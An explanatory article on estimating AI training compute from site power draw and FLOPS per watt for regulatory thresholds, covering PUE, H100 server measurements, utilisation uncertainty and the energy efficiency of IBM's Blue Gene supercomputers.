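# Power draw and FLOPS per watt as a proxy for AI training compute

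## Training compute, electric power and why one might stand for the other

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model, that is, to adjust its internal numbers until it does its task well. For the largest models, the total exceeds 10^25. The European Union and, for a time, the United States have used training compute to decide which models need oversight, because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. People outside the developer cannot easily count the operations. Every operation uses energy, however, and energy use is easier to observe because utilities meter it and sites that consume a great deal of it are hard to hide. Researchers have therefore asked how far power draw can stand in for training compute. The answer depends largely on FLOPS per watt, the amount of arithmetic a machine does per unit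 of energy, which differs widely between machines and has risen steeply over the past decade.

### Operations, speed, energy and power

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Each operation is a single multiplication or addition of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. FLOP counts the operations, while FLOP/s, or FLOPS in an older spelling, measures speed in operations per second. Energy and power are related in the same way. Energy is an amount, measured in joules or in the kilowatt-hours of a household bill (one kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules). Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts, and one watt is one joule per second.

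Take a laptop that performs 10^12 operations per second while it draws 50 watts. In an hour it completes 3.6 × 10^15 operations and uses 180,000 joules, or 0.05 kilowatt-hours. Dividing the operations by the joules gives 2 × 10^10 operations per joule. Dividing the speed by the power draw gives the same figure, 2 × 10^10 FLOPS per watt. The two must agree, because the seconds cancel:

FLOPS per watt = (operations ÷ second) ÷ (joules ÷ second) = operations ÷ joule

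The inverse of FLOPS per watt is the energy per operation, here 50 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). At its steady 10^12 operations per second, the laptop would need about 317,000 years to reach 10^25 operations.

### Why rules count operations

European legislators wanted to identify the models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* explains that the full range of a model's abilities may become clearer only after it is released and in use. A regulator who wants to act earlier needs an approximation, and the recital names training compute as one.

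*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons for basing rules on training compute. Compute correlates with capability. Developers can estimate it while still planning a run. Third parties, such as the cloud company that rents out the machines, could in principle check it without seeing the developer's secrets. It also correlates with cost, so a rule based on it applies to the best-funded developers and not to small ones. The study adds that the measure is hard to game, since a developer who cuts training compute also gives up capability, at least under current training methods.

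The evidence for the first reason is stronger for next-word prediction than for practical tasks. Across 231 language models, those with larger training runs were better at predicting the next word, which is what the main phase of training optimises. Erben and colleagues describe the correlation between compute and average performance over many tasks as weak, though still useful for forecasting benchmark results. They do not regard compute as a reliable predictor of performance on any single task, but they still rate it the best measure available before a model is in use.

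The US figure came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). These figures were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set more detailed conditions. Companies also had to report computing clusters whose machines were in one data center, were connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Running at that maximum, such a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. These requirements ended when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders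 and Actions* (2025) lists it by number.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model (one able to do a wide range of tasks) is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package, but the consolidated text of July 27, 2026 keeps this threshold. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure.

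The right threshold is disputed. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26. They argue that 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators can examine only a limited number. They would use compute to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models at any time, and would review the threshold twice a year. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, so it serves as a first filter.

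### What electricity offers a regulator

A threshold set in operations depends on an accurate count of them. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says developers may estimate the count from the hardware, by tracking the chips they used, or from the model's architecture, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Both methods rely on the developer's own records. Erben and colleagues suggest asking for both estimates and comparing them, which would expose careless reporting but would be less effective against a developer who falsified both sets of figures consistently.

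Power is an attractive proxy because it can be measured independently of the developer. The utility has its own meter, and reading it doesn't require trusting or even seeing the developer's software. A site also cannot draw more than its grid connection and its own generators can supply, which physically limits the computing inside. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, and the equipment needed to remove that much heat is visible from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, estimates that a facility with the capacity of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI accelerator (a chip for the parallel arithmetic of AI), draws about 10 megawatts day and night. Such a facility needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which would look odd on a building with a footprint of only about 2,000 square metres.

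The same authors caution that a large flat load is a reason to look further but does not identify an AI site, because smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw 10 megawatts around the clock. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more doubtful. They expect it to be hard to work out what chips are doing from their power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the inspector, and they would rather track the chips themselves than search for secret data centers.

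EU law already lets energy substitute for a count of operations in a limited way. Annex XIII of the AI Act, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists training compute among the criteria the Commission uses to designate a model. Compute can be measured in floating-point operations or "indicated by" other variables, such as the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training. Annex XI requires developers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models. The Commission has been consulting on how to measure this consumption. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission thinks a full picture of energy efficiency and carbon footprint requires data on computation and hardware as well as electricity. Some rules set limits directly in megawatts.

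### From site energy to capability

Four quantities lie between the meter and the thing a regulator cares about: the energy that enters the site, the energy that reaches the computers and their chips, the operations that those chips perform, and the capability of the model that results. The steps as far as operations fit in one formula:

operations = site energy ÷ PUE × operations per joule achieved

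PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. Dividing by it removes the share that goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. A site with a PUE of 1.25 delivers 80% of its electricity to the computers. The last term is the arithmetic the computers do per joule delivered to them. It uses achieved efficiency because a chip's advertised FLOPS per watt describes its peak speed, which real training runs only partly reach. Chips wait for data and for one another, and the memory, processors and network around them use energy too.

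The formula multiplies its terms, so a proportional error in any of them carries over in full to the result. An inspector who assumes twice the true number of operations per joule will overstate the training compute by a factor of two, even if the power measurement is accurate. By comparison, the EU tolerates an error of 30% in developers' own estimates. PUE is a smaller source of error because it cannot fall below one and is usually close to one at large modern sites. Most of the uncertainty lies in the operations per joule, which depend on the chip, the software and the number format (how many bits represent each number). The American and European thresholds both count operations equally regardless of format, although multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes far less energy than multiplying two 64-bit numbers.

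This term also changes over time. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that the power draw of the largest training runs has grown about 2.1-fold a year, while their training compute has grown about fourfold. It attributes the gap to more efficient hardware (a 12-fold improvement in ten years), number formats with fewer bits (8-fold) and longer runs (4-fold). Together these make a 384-fold change, or about 1.8-fold a year over a decade, which is roughly the ratio of the two growth rates. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 took 3.1 × 10^23 operations at 4.8 megawatts, and DeepSeek-V3, from the end of 2024, took 3.4 × 10^24 at 2.7 megawatts. DeepSeek-V3 therefore used eleven times the operations on a little over half the power, so a conversion factor based on GPT-3 would underestimate its training compute about 20-fold.

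### Capacity, energy used and two kinds of failure

Part of that gap comes from longer runs, which use more energy without drawing more power. Power is the rate of energy use, so a site's maximum draw limits the speed of its computers and, for a given length of run, the size of the largest model it could train. The total energy used over some months limits how many operations the computers can have performed in that time. Executive Order 14110 made the same distinction in its reporting thresholds, which were set in operations for models and in operations per second for clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise distinguish agreements that limit total operations from those that limit processing speed.

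Confusing power draw with training compute leads to mistakes, because a site with modest power can do a lot of computation if it runs for long enough. Epoch AI's table includes two examples from early 2025. Nvidia trained one of its Cosmos video models at about 13 megawatts, using 2.8 × 10^24 operations. Huawei trained its language model Pangu Ultra at about 6.2 megawatts, using 1.1 × 10^25. Pangu Ultra's training run drew about half the power but used about four times as many operations, enough to cross the EU's threshold of 10^25. A regulator ranking the two by megawatts would have put the smaller training run first.

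Energy use is more closely related to a threshold set in operations, but it shows only how much computation may have been done. The same energy could have gone to answering users' questions, to experiments or to a failed training run. Training for one model may also be spread across several sites, in which case each site's meter records only part of it. Scher and Thiergart cite this kind of distributed training as one reason for tracking chips instead of buildings.

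The most obvious way the proxy can fail is by giving the wrong number of operations. This happens when the estimate uses a poor guess for the PUE or the operations per joule, or counts energy that went to something other than training. Better information, such as a list of the installed chips, a log of the jobs or a measurement of the cooling load, can correct the error, at least in principle.

The other failure occurs when the operation count is right but is no longer a good guide to what the model can do. Developers keep finding methods that reach the same ability with fewer operations, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. They have also moved some of the computation to stages that the older relationship between compute and capability did not cover. Erben and colleagues point to DeepSeek's R1 model, where about 20% of the compute went to post-training, the refinement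 that follows the main phase of learning, and to models such as OpenAI's o1 that compute for longer when they answer a question. Computation used to answer questions is not training compute, though it also adds to the electricity bill.

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of what might make this necessary. The two affect a threshold in operations differently. Better algorithms change how capable a model trained with 10^25 operations can be. Better hardware does not change that, but it lets more developers afford 10^25 operations and fit them into smaller sites. Better hardware would be a bigger problem for a threshold in megawatt-hours, because the number of operations possible within the same limit would rise with every new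 generation of chips.

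## Turning megawatts into a count of operations

Suppose a site draws a steady 100 megawatts and runs only Nvidia H100s. With a PUE of 1.3, about 77 MW reach the computers. An H100 and its share of the server around it draw about 1 kilowatt, so the site has power for about 77,000 chips. Each can do at most 989 trillion operations per second in FP16, a 16-bit number format, which makes 7.6 × 10^19 per second for the whole site. Real training might achieve 35% of that, or 2.7 × 10^19. Over 90 days, the site performs about 2 × 10^26 operations:

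100 MW ÷ 1.3 ÷ 1 kW × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.35 × 7.78 × 10^6 s ≈ 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The site uses 216 gigawatt-hours, and its computers perform about 350 billion operations per joule. At this rate, a training run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over four days. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office, according to WilmerHale. The run reaches 10^26 operations, the figure in the revoked US order, after about six weeks.

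Of these numbers, only the 989 trillion comes from a data sheet. The rest are assumptions, and even "100 MW" is ambiguous. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, report that a grid planner complained of not knowing how much electricity a facility with a claimed load of 100 MW would use. The claim may refer to the equipment's rated power, or include buildings the owner has not yet financed, but the conversion needs the average power drawn during the training run.

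### Power usage effectiveness

An operator can calculate a site's PUE by dividing the metered electricity entering the site by the metered electricity reaching the computing equipment. An outsider usually has only the first figure and must estimate the ratio from similar sites. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average PUE of 1.52 among 644 operators. The average has changed little in seven years because old buildings stay in use. The respondents' largest sites averaged 1.45, and 23% of respondents worked at a site with a PUE below 1.3.

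Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports that large, modern facilities do better, routinely reaching 1.3 or lower. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the capacity of AI data centers. In its own estimates, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere. Peak values run slightly above the annual average because cooling needs more power on hot days. A range of 1.1 to 1.5 therefore covers most large AI sites, and the estimated number of chips is 36% higher at 1.1 than at 1.5.

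Cooling overhead could be higher at a small, improvised site. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) allows for cooling that adds 30% to 110% to the power draw of a hidden group of 16 H100s.

PUE also depends on where the cooling happens. Fans inside a server, such as the twelve fan modules in Nvidia's H100 server, count as computing equipment because they run off the server's own plug. If the operator switches to liquid cooling, some of that load moves to pumps and chillers outside the server. PUE can then rise even though the site uses less electricity for the same work. Donnellan and colleagues recommend PUE for tracking one site over time or broad trends, but advise against using it to compare a few different sites.

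### From server to chip

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, so eight of them total 5.6 kW. The DGX H100 server that holds them is rated at 10.2 kW because it also powers processors, memory, networking and fans. Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies this ratio of server to chip power, 1.82, to every training run on more than one chip.

For sites built around Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates peak site power by multiplying GPU power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for switches and management machines outside the servers, and by a peak PUE of 1.4. The product is 2.44, so the GPUs account for about 41% of the site's power at peak. *From Chips to Grids*, a study of AI clusters in Europe by the think tank interface, gives similar shares of about 40% for the GPUs and 55–65% for whole servers.

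The worked example left out the equipment between servers. Adding 14% for it lowers the estimates to about 67,000 chips and 1.8 × 10^26 operations in total.

All these ratios come from rated power, the most a manufacturer says the equipment will draw. At 10.2 kW per server, each H100 would account for 1.28 kW. The example used 1 kW because servers draw less than their rating in practice.

### Measurements of an H100 server

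In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power draw of a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They took readings at the rack's power distribution unit while the server trained two models. They trained ResNet-152, an image classifier, from scratch on 50,000 small pictures. They also further trained Llama2-13b, a language model with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), to answer questions about images. For comparison, they measured the server while idle and during a stress test that kept the GPUs multiplying matrices continuously.

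| Workload | Median power | Duration | Energy | Average GPU load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | – | – | – |
| ResNet-152, batches of 512 images | 4.68 kW | 26.8 h | 123 kWh | 36% |
| ResNet-152, batches of 4,096 images | 6.26 kW | 5.3 h | 30 kWh | 77% |
| Llama2-13b | 7.92 kW | 8 h | 62 kWh | 93% |
| Stress test, GPUs only | 7.97 kW | 1 h | 8 kWh | 100% |
| Stress test, GPUs and CPUs | 8.43 kW | 1.3 h | 10.5 kWh | 100% |

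The highest draw during training was about 8.4 kW, 18% below the server's 10.2 kW rating. A stress test that pushed the GPUs, CPUs and memory close to their limits at the same time reached only 8.48 kW, so a training run on this server is unlikely to come near the rating.

The two ResNet runs matter more for converting energy to operations. Both trained the same network on the same images for 200 passes, so they needed almost the same number of operations. They differed only in batch size, the number of images the network processes before each parameter update. With small batches the GPUs sat partly idle, so the server drew less power but ran five times as long and used four times the energy. An inspector estimating operations from energy alone would have concluded that the small-batch run did four times as much computation.

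That job is an extreme case. When Newkirk and colleagues reused the data, they excluded the small-batch run as an outlier because memory transfers, rather than arithmetic, probably limited its speed. A company paying for thousands of GPUs has a strong reason to fix such a problem.

Latif and colleagues tested only one server, so the follow-up added power logs from runs on up to 64 servers, which the company Sustainable Metal Cloud had submitted to the MLPerf industry benchmark. The combined data had 116,646 readings from nine workloads. The heaviest workloads averaged no more than 76% of the rating, with the highest average at 7.79 kW per server. A run of the GPT-3 benchmark on 64 servers (512 chips) averaged 7.67 kW per server, so average power was similar at both scales. The largest commercial clusters have tens of thousands of chips and may behave differently. In the language-model runs,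 power dropped at intervals while chips waited to exchange results, which kept the average below the peak.

Newkirk and colleagues then fitted a formula for a server's average power:

average power = 1.86 kW + β × log(x) ÷ (5.11 + log(x))

Here x is the number of operations each server performs in one training step, 1.86 kW is the idle draw, and β is 6.89 kW for language models and 6.28 kW for image classifiers. Power climbs quickly from idle and then flattens as the work per step grows. Multiplying the formula's power by the length of the run gave energy estimates that were off by about 11% on average for the runs used to fit it, and 5% for four others. Estimates based on the chips' rated power were off by 27% on average, and those based on the server's rated power by 37%. A second tally in the same paper has errors of 22% and 42% for these two methods.

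For 20,000 H100s training for 90 days, the paper's formula gives 49 GWh, while the server's rated power gives 68 GWh. Rated power therefore overestimates the energy when the number of chips is known. An inspector who starts from the energy and uses rated power would instead underestimate the number of chips. At 1.28 kW each, the 100 MW site would seem to hold 60,000 H100s instead of 77,000, and the estimate would fall to 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

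Operators can use the gap between rated and actual power draw to install more servers. Brookhaven supplies 70 kW to racks of five servers, which leaves about 27% in reserve if every server draws its full rating. Latif and colleagues conclude that a sixth server would fit without reducing that margin. A site that plans this way has more computing capacity for its grid connection than the servers' ratings imply.

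### Utilisation

Utilisation here means the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that the training run achieves. Developers measure it by multiplying the number of tokens (pieces of text) the cluster processes per second by the operations each token requires, then dividing by the combined peak speed of all the chips. The GPU load in the Brookhaven table instead measures how busy the chips are. A busy chip may still be waiting for data from its memory, so a load of 93% can occur with a much lower utilisation.

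Erben and colleagues give 20–60% as the usual range for language models, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% for large runs.

Some developers do worse. The Information reported that xAI was reaching about 11% across its roughly 500,000 GPUs, according to someone who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a rival firm called that figure appallingly low, but said most of xAI's competitors had difficulty getting past 40%. Part of the reason is that researchers train in bursts, then stop to study the results. A figure for a whole fleet over several weeks therefore tends to be lower than one for a single run while it is running.

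Power readings are a poor guide to utilisation. In the data of Newkirk and colleagues, a training step of the GPT-3 benchmark took about 20,000 times as many operations per server as a step of one ResNet run, yet the server's average power was only 21% higher. Steps differ in length, so operations per step don't measure operations per second, but the fitted curve is still nearly flat for heavy workloads. The curve can predict power well from operations, but when it is used to estimate operations from power, a small error in the power reading becomes a very large error in the estimate.

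### Downtime and other uses of the site

Hardware failures lower utilisation less than their frequency suggests. Failures interrupted the training of Meta's Llama 3 about every three hours, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowered utilisation by only about 1%. They expect a failure roughly every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Longer stoppages would lower utilisation more, but some of the loss would show up in the measured power, because an idle H100 server draws about a quarter of its training power.

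The share of the site that does training is much harder to pin down. xAI built its Colossus 1 cluster in Memphis to compete at the frontier of AI development, and the cluster grew to more than 220,000 accelerators. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic now uses it for inference (answering users' requests) because its mix of chip types made it unsuitable for training xAI's Grok models. None of its electricity should therefore still be counted as training. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that even a complete analysis of a data center often doesn't show who uses it or how much of it each company has, because rental agreements are often secret.

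How regulators define training compute also matters. Erben and colleagues recommend excluding experiments and abandoned runs that do not feed into the final model, although the meter also records the electricity these use.

### How far the estimate can move

The table recalculates the 100 MW example twice, first with every input at the end of its range that gives the fewest operations, then with every input at the other end. Power per chip ranges from 0.9 kW, close to the fitted formula's prediction, to the rated 1.28 kW. The 10% downtime in the low case is a guess, well above the 1% reported for Llama 3. In every case, the whole site is used for training.

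| Input | Low | Worked example | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Power per H100 with its share of the server | 1.28 kW | 1 kW | 0.9 kW |
| Number of H100s | 52,000 | 77,000 | 101,000 |
| Utilisation | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Time in operation | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Operations in 90 days | 7.2 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^26 |

The high result is about 6.5 times the low one. Utilisation contributes a factor of 3, power per chip 1.4, PUE 1.4 and downtime 1.1. An inspector who learned the true utilisation would cut the spread to a factor of about 2.2. The inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the range narrows to roughly 1 × 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^26 operations.

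Erben and colleagues put the usual length of a training run at two to four months, which adds another factor of two in uncertainty if the inspector cannot tell when training began and ended. The estimate also depends on the chip type, since newer chips do more work per joule, and on the number format, since H100s have twice the peak speed in an 8-bit format.

The power reading cannot show whether a model exceeded 10^26 operations, because the low case falls short of that figure and the high case is well past it. The reading is more informative about the EU's 10^25 threshold. To stay below that threshold, training would have to use less than 14% of the site in the low case, and less than about 2% in the high case. An inspector could reasonably ask the operator of such a site what the rest of it was used for.

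The error is comparable to that of other outside estimates. Epoch AI labels a training compute figure "confident" when it expects the figure to be within a factor of three of the truth 90% of the time. An estimate with a known chip count and an assumed utilisation normally gets that label. Estimates based mostly on guesses about hardware and duration may be off by a factor of 31. Both ranges are far wider than the 30% error the Commission allows developers, who can measure their own utilisation.

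### A test on published training runs

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, can serve as a check because its operations can be counted without hardware data. The rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of training text, with two for the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and four for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. This gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A more detailed count, which allows for the long texts used in part of the training, gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more.

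Meta used 16,384 H100s, which at peak speed would have needed 27 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At 35% utilisation, the run would have taken about 30 million chip-hours, or 77 days, which is within the usual two to four months. At 1 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.09, it would have used about 33 GWh.

An inspector would start from the other end, with the power. Epoch AI estimates 22 MW for this run. Applying the worked example's assumptions to 22 MW, including the 90 days, gives 4.6 × 10^25 operations, about 20% too many. The same assumptions can be tried on three other models in Epoch AI's table:

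| Model | Estimated power | Operations by the worked example's method | Operations in Epoch AI's table | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 22 MW | 4.6 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.7 MW | 5.6 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.6 |
| Apertus 70B (ETH Zurich and partners) | 5.5 MW | 1.1 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 110 MW | 2.3 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 0.65 |

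All four results are within a factor of two, which is better than the spread of 6.5 would suggest. However, Epoch AI calculates power from the number of chips and their rated draw, so the table tests the assumptions about utilisation and duration but is only a weak test of the step from a real meter reading to a number of chips.

That step can be approximated for Llama 3.1 405B. If its 2,048 servers drew 7.8 kW each, like the heaviest workload that Newkirk and colleagues measured, a meter at the site would have shown about 17 MW instead of 22 MW. The method then gives 3.6 × 10^25 operations, about 5% too low. This agreement is partly luck, because two probable errors offset each other. A PUE of 1.3 is probably too high for Meta, whose data centers Epoch AI considers about as efficient as Google's, and 90 days is probably too long.

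At 110 MW and 35% utilisation, the site that trained Grok 3 would have needed 138 days to perform 3.5 × 10^26 operations. To finish in 90 days, it would have needed 54% utilisation. An electricity bill for the whole period could show which duration is more accurate, but xAI would still have to provide the utilisation figure.

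## Why Blue Gene's slow cores did more work per watt

The estimate for the 100 MW site assumed H100s. Other machines get more or less arithmetic from the same electricity, partly because of their designers' choice of clock speed and voltage. IBM's Blue Gene, a family of supercomputers installed mostly at government laboratories from 2004, shows how large the effect can be. Its engineers chose slow processor cores (the parts of a chip that each run their own instructions) and got more speed from each watt.

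### Voltage, clock frequency and power

A chip calculates by switching transistors on and off in time with a clock signal. Each switch moves a little electric charge, which takes energy. Engineers approximate the power this uses as:

switching power ≈ activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

Activity is the share of circuits that switch in each clock cycle. Capacitance is the charge the circuits hold per volt, and it grows with the number of circuits.

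A slower clock lets a designer lower a chip's voltage, because transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage and the longer clock cycle gives them time to finish. The switching energy per operation falls with the square of the voltage. Lowering the clock alone saves no switching energy on a given job, because a chip at half the clock uses half the switching power for twice as long.

Suppose one fast core uses 100 watts of switching power. Another design has two cores, each at half the clock and 80% of the voltage. Each slow core uses 100 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 32 watts, so the pair uses 64 watts, 36% less than the fast core, for the same peak speed. However, the pair needs twice as many circuits, and it needs software that can keep both cores busy.

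Voltage often rises roughly in line with clock frequency, in which case power grows roughly with the cube of the frequency. *GreenLLM* (2025), a paper on running language models with less energy, includes this approximation. By that rule, a core at half speed would need an eighth of the power. Real chips save less, because circuits stop working reliably below a certain voltage and some of the power does not depend on the clock.

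Transistors leak current even when they are not switching, so a chip draws some power at any clock speed. If every core in the example also drew a constant 20 watts, the fast core would use 120 watts and the slow pair 104, and the saving would shrink from 36% to 13%. At very low clocks this constant power dominates, because the chip draws it for longer to finish the same job, so energy per operation is lowest at some intermediate clock. In the *GreenLLM* tests, the best setting for processing a user's prompt was around 1 GHz on a chip that could run at 1.41 GHz.

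### IBM's choice of a 700 MHz core

The reasoning behind the first Blue Gene starts from the heat that a rack of computers gives off. Gara, Blumrich and colleagues (2005), in *Overview of the Blue Gene/L system architecture*, set it out as a simple product:

speed per rack = speed per watt × watts per rack

Blue Gene's engineers treated the heat that air cooling could remove from a rack, about 20 kilowatts, as fixed, so they could make a rack faster only by getting more speed from each watt. They found that a low-frequency PowerPC core, which IBM had developed for embedded systems (computers built into other equipment), did 2 to 10 times as much work per watt as high-frequency microprocessors. They built the machine around this core and ran it at 700 MHz.

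Each Blue Gene/L chip had two of these cores and a peak speed of 5.6 gigaflops, or 5.6 billion operations per second, in the 64-bit format FP64. With its memory, the chip formed a node. A rack held 1,024 nodes and drew 27.5 kW, somewhat more than the round figure in the original reasoning:

1,024 × 5.6 gigaflops ÷ 27,500 W ≈ 0.21 gigaflops per watt

The full machine had 64 racks, so it would draw about 1.8 MW for a peak speed of about 360 teraflops (trillions of operations per second). Gara and colleagues estimated that a machine of the same speed with conventional processors would need more than 10 MW and possibly close to 20 MW, or roughly 6 to 11 times as much power.

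IBM had an interest in that comparison, but other evidence points the same way. *IBM Enters Petascale Era with Blue Gene/P* (Feldman, 2007), a trade-press report on the next model, put Blue Gene/L at 0.23 gigaflops per watt and most supercomputers with x86 processors, the type in ordinary PCs and servers, at about a tenth of that. These figures are based on peak speed, and the one for Blue Gene/L fits a rack power of 25 kW, which IBM also used. On Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large set of equations, Blue Gene/L reached about 75% of its peak, or about 0.16 gigaflops per watt at 27.5 kW per rack.

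Salapura, Bickford and colleagues (2005), in *Power and Performance Optimization at the System Level*, explained why IBM preferred more nodes to faster ones. If voltage has to rise in step with the clock, a core that runs 1% faster uses about 2% more energy for the same job. Adding nodes can shorten the job without using extra energy, as long as the software divides the work perfectly.

In a test of NAMD, a program that simulates molecules, a fixed problem of 92,224 atoms ran about 25 times as fast on 128 nodes as on 4. The larger system had 32 times as many nodes, so the job used about 28% more energy. Making the four nodes 25 times as fast by raising clock speed and voltage together would have increased the energy 625-fold. No chip can cover such a range, but the calculation shows how quickly energy use rises with core speed.

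Besides its slow clock, each core had a double arithmetic unit that performed four operations per cycle from a single instruction, so it spent less energy fetching and issuing instructions. IBM also put the cores, part of the memory and the network connections on one chip, so fewer signals had to travel between chips, which takes a lot of power.

### Blue Gene/P and Blue Gene/Q

IBM announced Blue Gene/P in June 2007. It had four cores per chip and an 850 MHz clock, slightly faster than Blue Gene/L's. A rack reached 13.9 teraflops and drew 40 kW, or about 0.35 gigaflops per watt. The rack was about 2.4 times as fast as a Blue Gene/L rack and drew about 45% more power. The closest rival Feldman mentions was SiCortex, whose clusters used a different kind of processor, MIPS, and reached 0.32 gigaflops per watt.

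For the third generation, Blue Gene/Q, IBM made FLOPS per watt an explicit requirement for the chip. *The IBM Blue Gene/Q Compute Chip* (Haring, Ohmacht and colleagues, 2012) describes how IBM took a core that ran at 2.3 GHz in another of its chips and re-engineered it to run at 1.6 GHz and 0.8 volts. The lower voltage cut both switching power and leakage. Blue Gene/Q reached 2.0 gigaflops per watt, enough to lead the Green500 ranking of energy-efficient supercomputers.

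| | Blue Gene/L | Blue Gene/P | Blue Gene/Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First systems | 2004 | 2007 | 2011 |
| Clock | 700 MHz | 850 MHz | 1.6 GHz |
| Cores per chip for users' programs | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| FP64 operations per core per cycle | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Peak speed per chip | 5.6 gigaflops | 13.6 gigaflops | 204.8 gigaflops |
| Gigaflops per watt | 0.21 (peak) | 0.35 (peak) | 2.0 (Linpack) |

The last row understates the progress because the Blue Gene/Q figure comes from a benchmark run, while the other two are based on peak speeds. A 4,096-node Blue Gene/Q reached about 81% of its peak on Linpack, which would put the peak figure near 2.5 gigaflops per watt. That is about 12 times the figure for Blue Gene/L seven years earlier.

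Blue Gene's clock speed more than doubled between Blue Gene/L and Blue Gene/Q while its efficiency improved, so a low clock speed is not in itself a sign of efficiency. IBM made the Blue Gene/L chip on a 130-nanometre process and the Blue Gene/Q chip on a 45-nanometre one. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, and they let IBM fit more of them on each chip. Blue Gene/Q's chip was about 37 times as fast as Blue Gene/L's, with a factor of 8 from more cores, 2 from wider arithmetic units and 2.3 from the clock.

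### The price of many slow cores

A program gains from 65,536 slow nodes only if it can divide its work among them. If 0.1% of a calculation has to run on one node while the others wait, the program can never run more than 1,000 times as fast as on a single node, however many nodes share the rest. On the full Blue Gene/L, it would run about 985 times as fast. Gara and colleagues found that this limit, known as Amdahl's law, mattered little for the scientific programs they surveyed. Their developers had already removed nearly all the steps that had to run on one node so that the programs could run on earlier supercomputers. Communication among all the nodes and uneven division of the work were more common obstacles.

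IBM responded by giving Blue Gene/L five separate networks. The main one linked each node to six neighbours, which suits simulations of physical space in which each node handles one region. Another could add up numbers from every node, and a third signalled when all nodes had reached the same point in a program. Threads (independent streams of instructions) within a chip also have to coordinate. If 64 threads on a Blue Gene/Q chip each need a unique number, the usual method takes about 10,500 clock cycles. Haring and colleagues calculated that special circuits in the chip's shared memory could cut this to 334.

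More parts also mean more failures. If each node failed on average once in 100 years, a machine with 65,536 nodes would have a failure about every 13 hours. Salapura and colleagues expected nodes to fail during long calculations, so the system software periodically saved a program's state and could restart it from the last save. IBM also designed the hardware for reliability. According to Feldman, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told IBM that the lab's Blue Gene/L ran about ten times as long between failures as its machines built from standard parts.

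These strengths won few commercial customers. The smallest Blue Gene/P cost about $1.4 million, and Feldman reported that IBM had approached Wall Street firms without closing a sale. An IBM marketing manager wanted buyers to count power, cooling and downtime over three or four years, but many compared only purchase prices. The efficiency of a site's computers therefore depends partly on what limits its owner. An owner short of money may prefer fewer, faster chips, while one short of electricity has more reason to buy extra chips and run them slowly.

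### Power caps on AI accelerators

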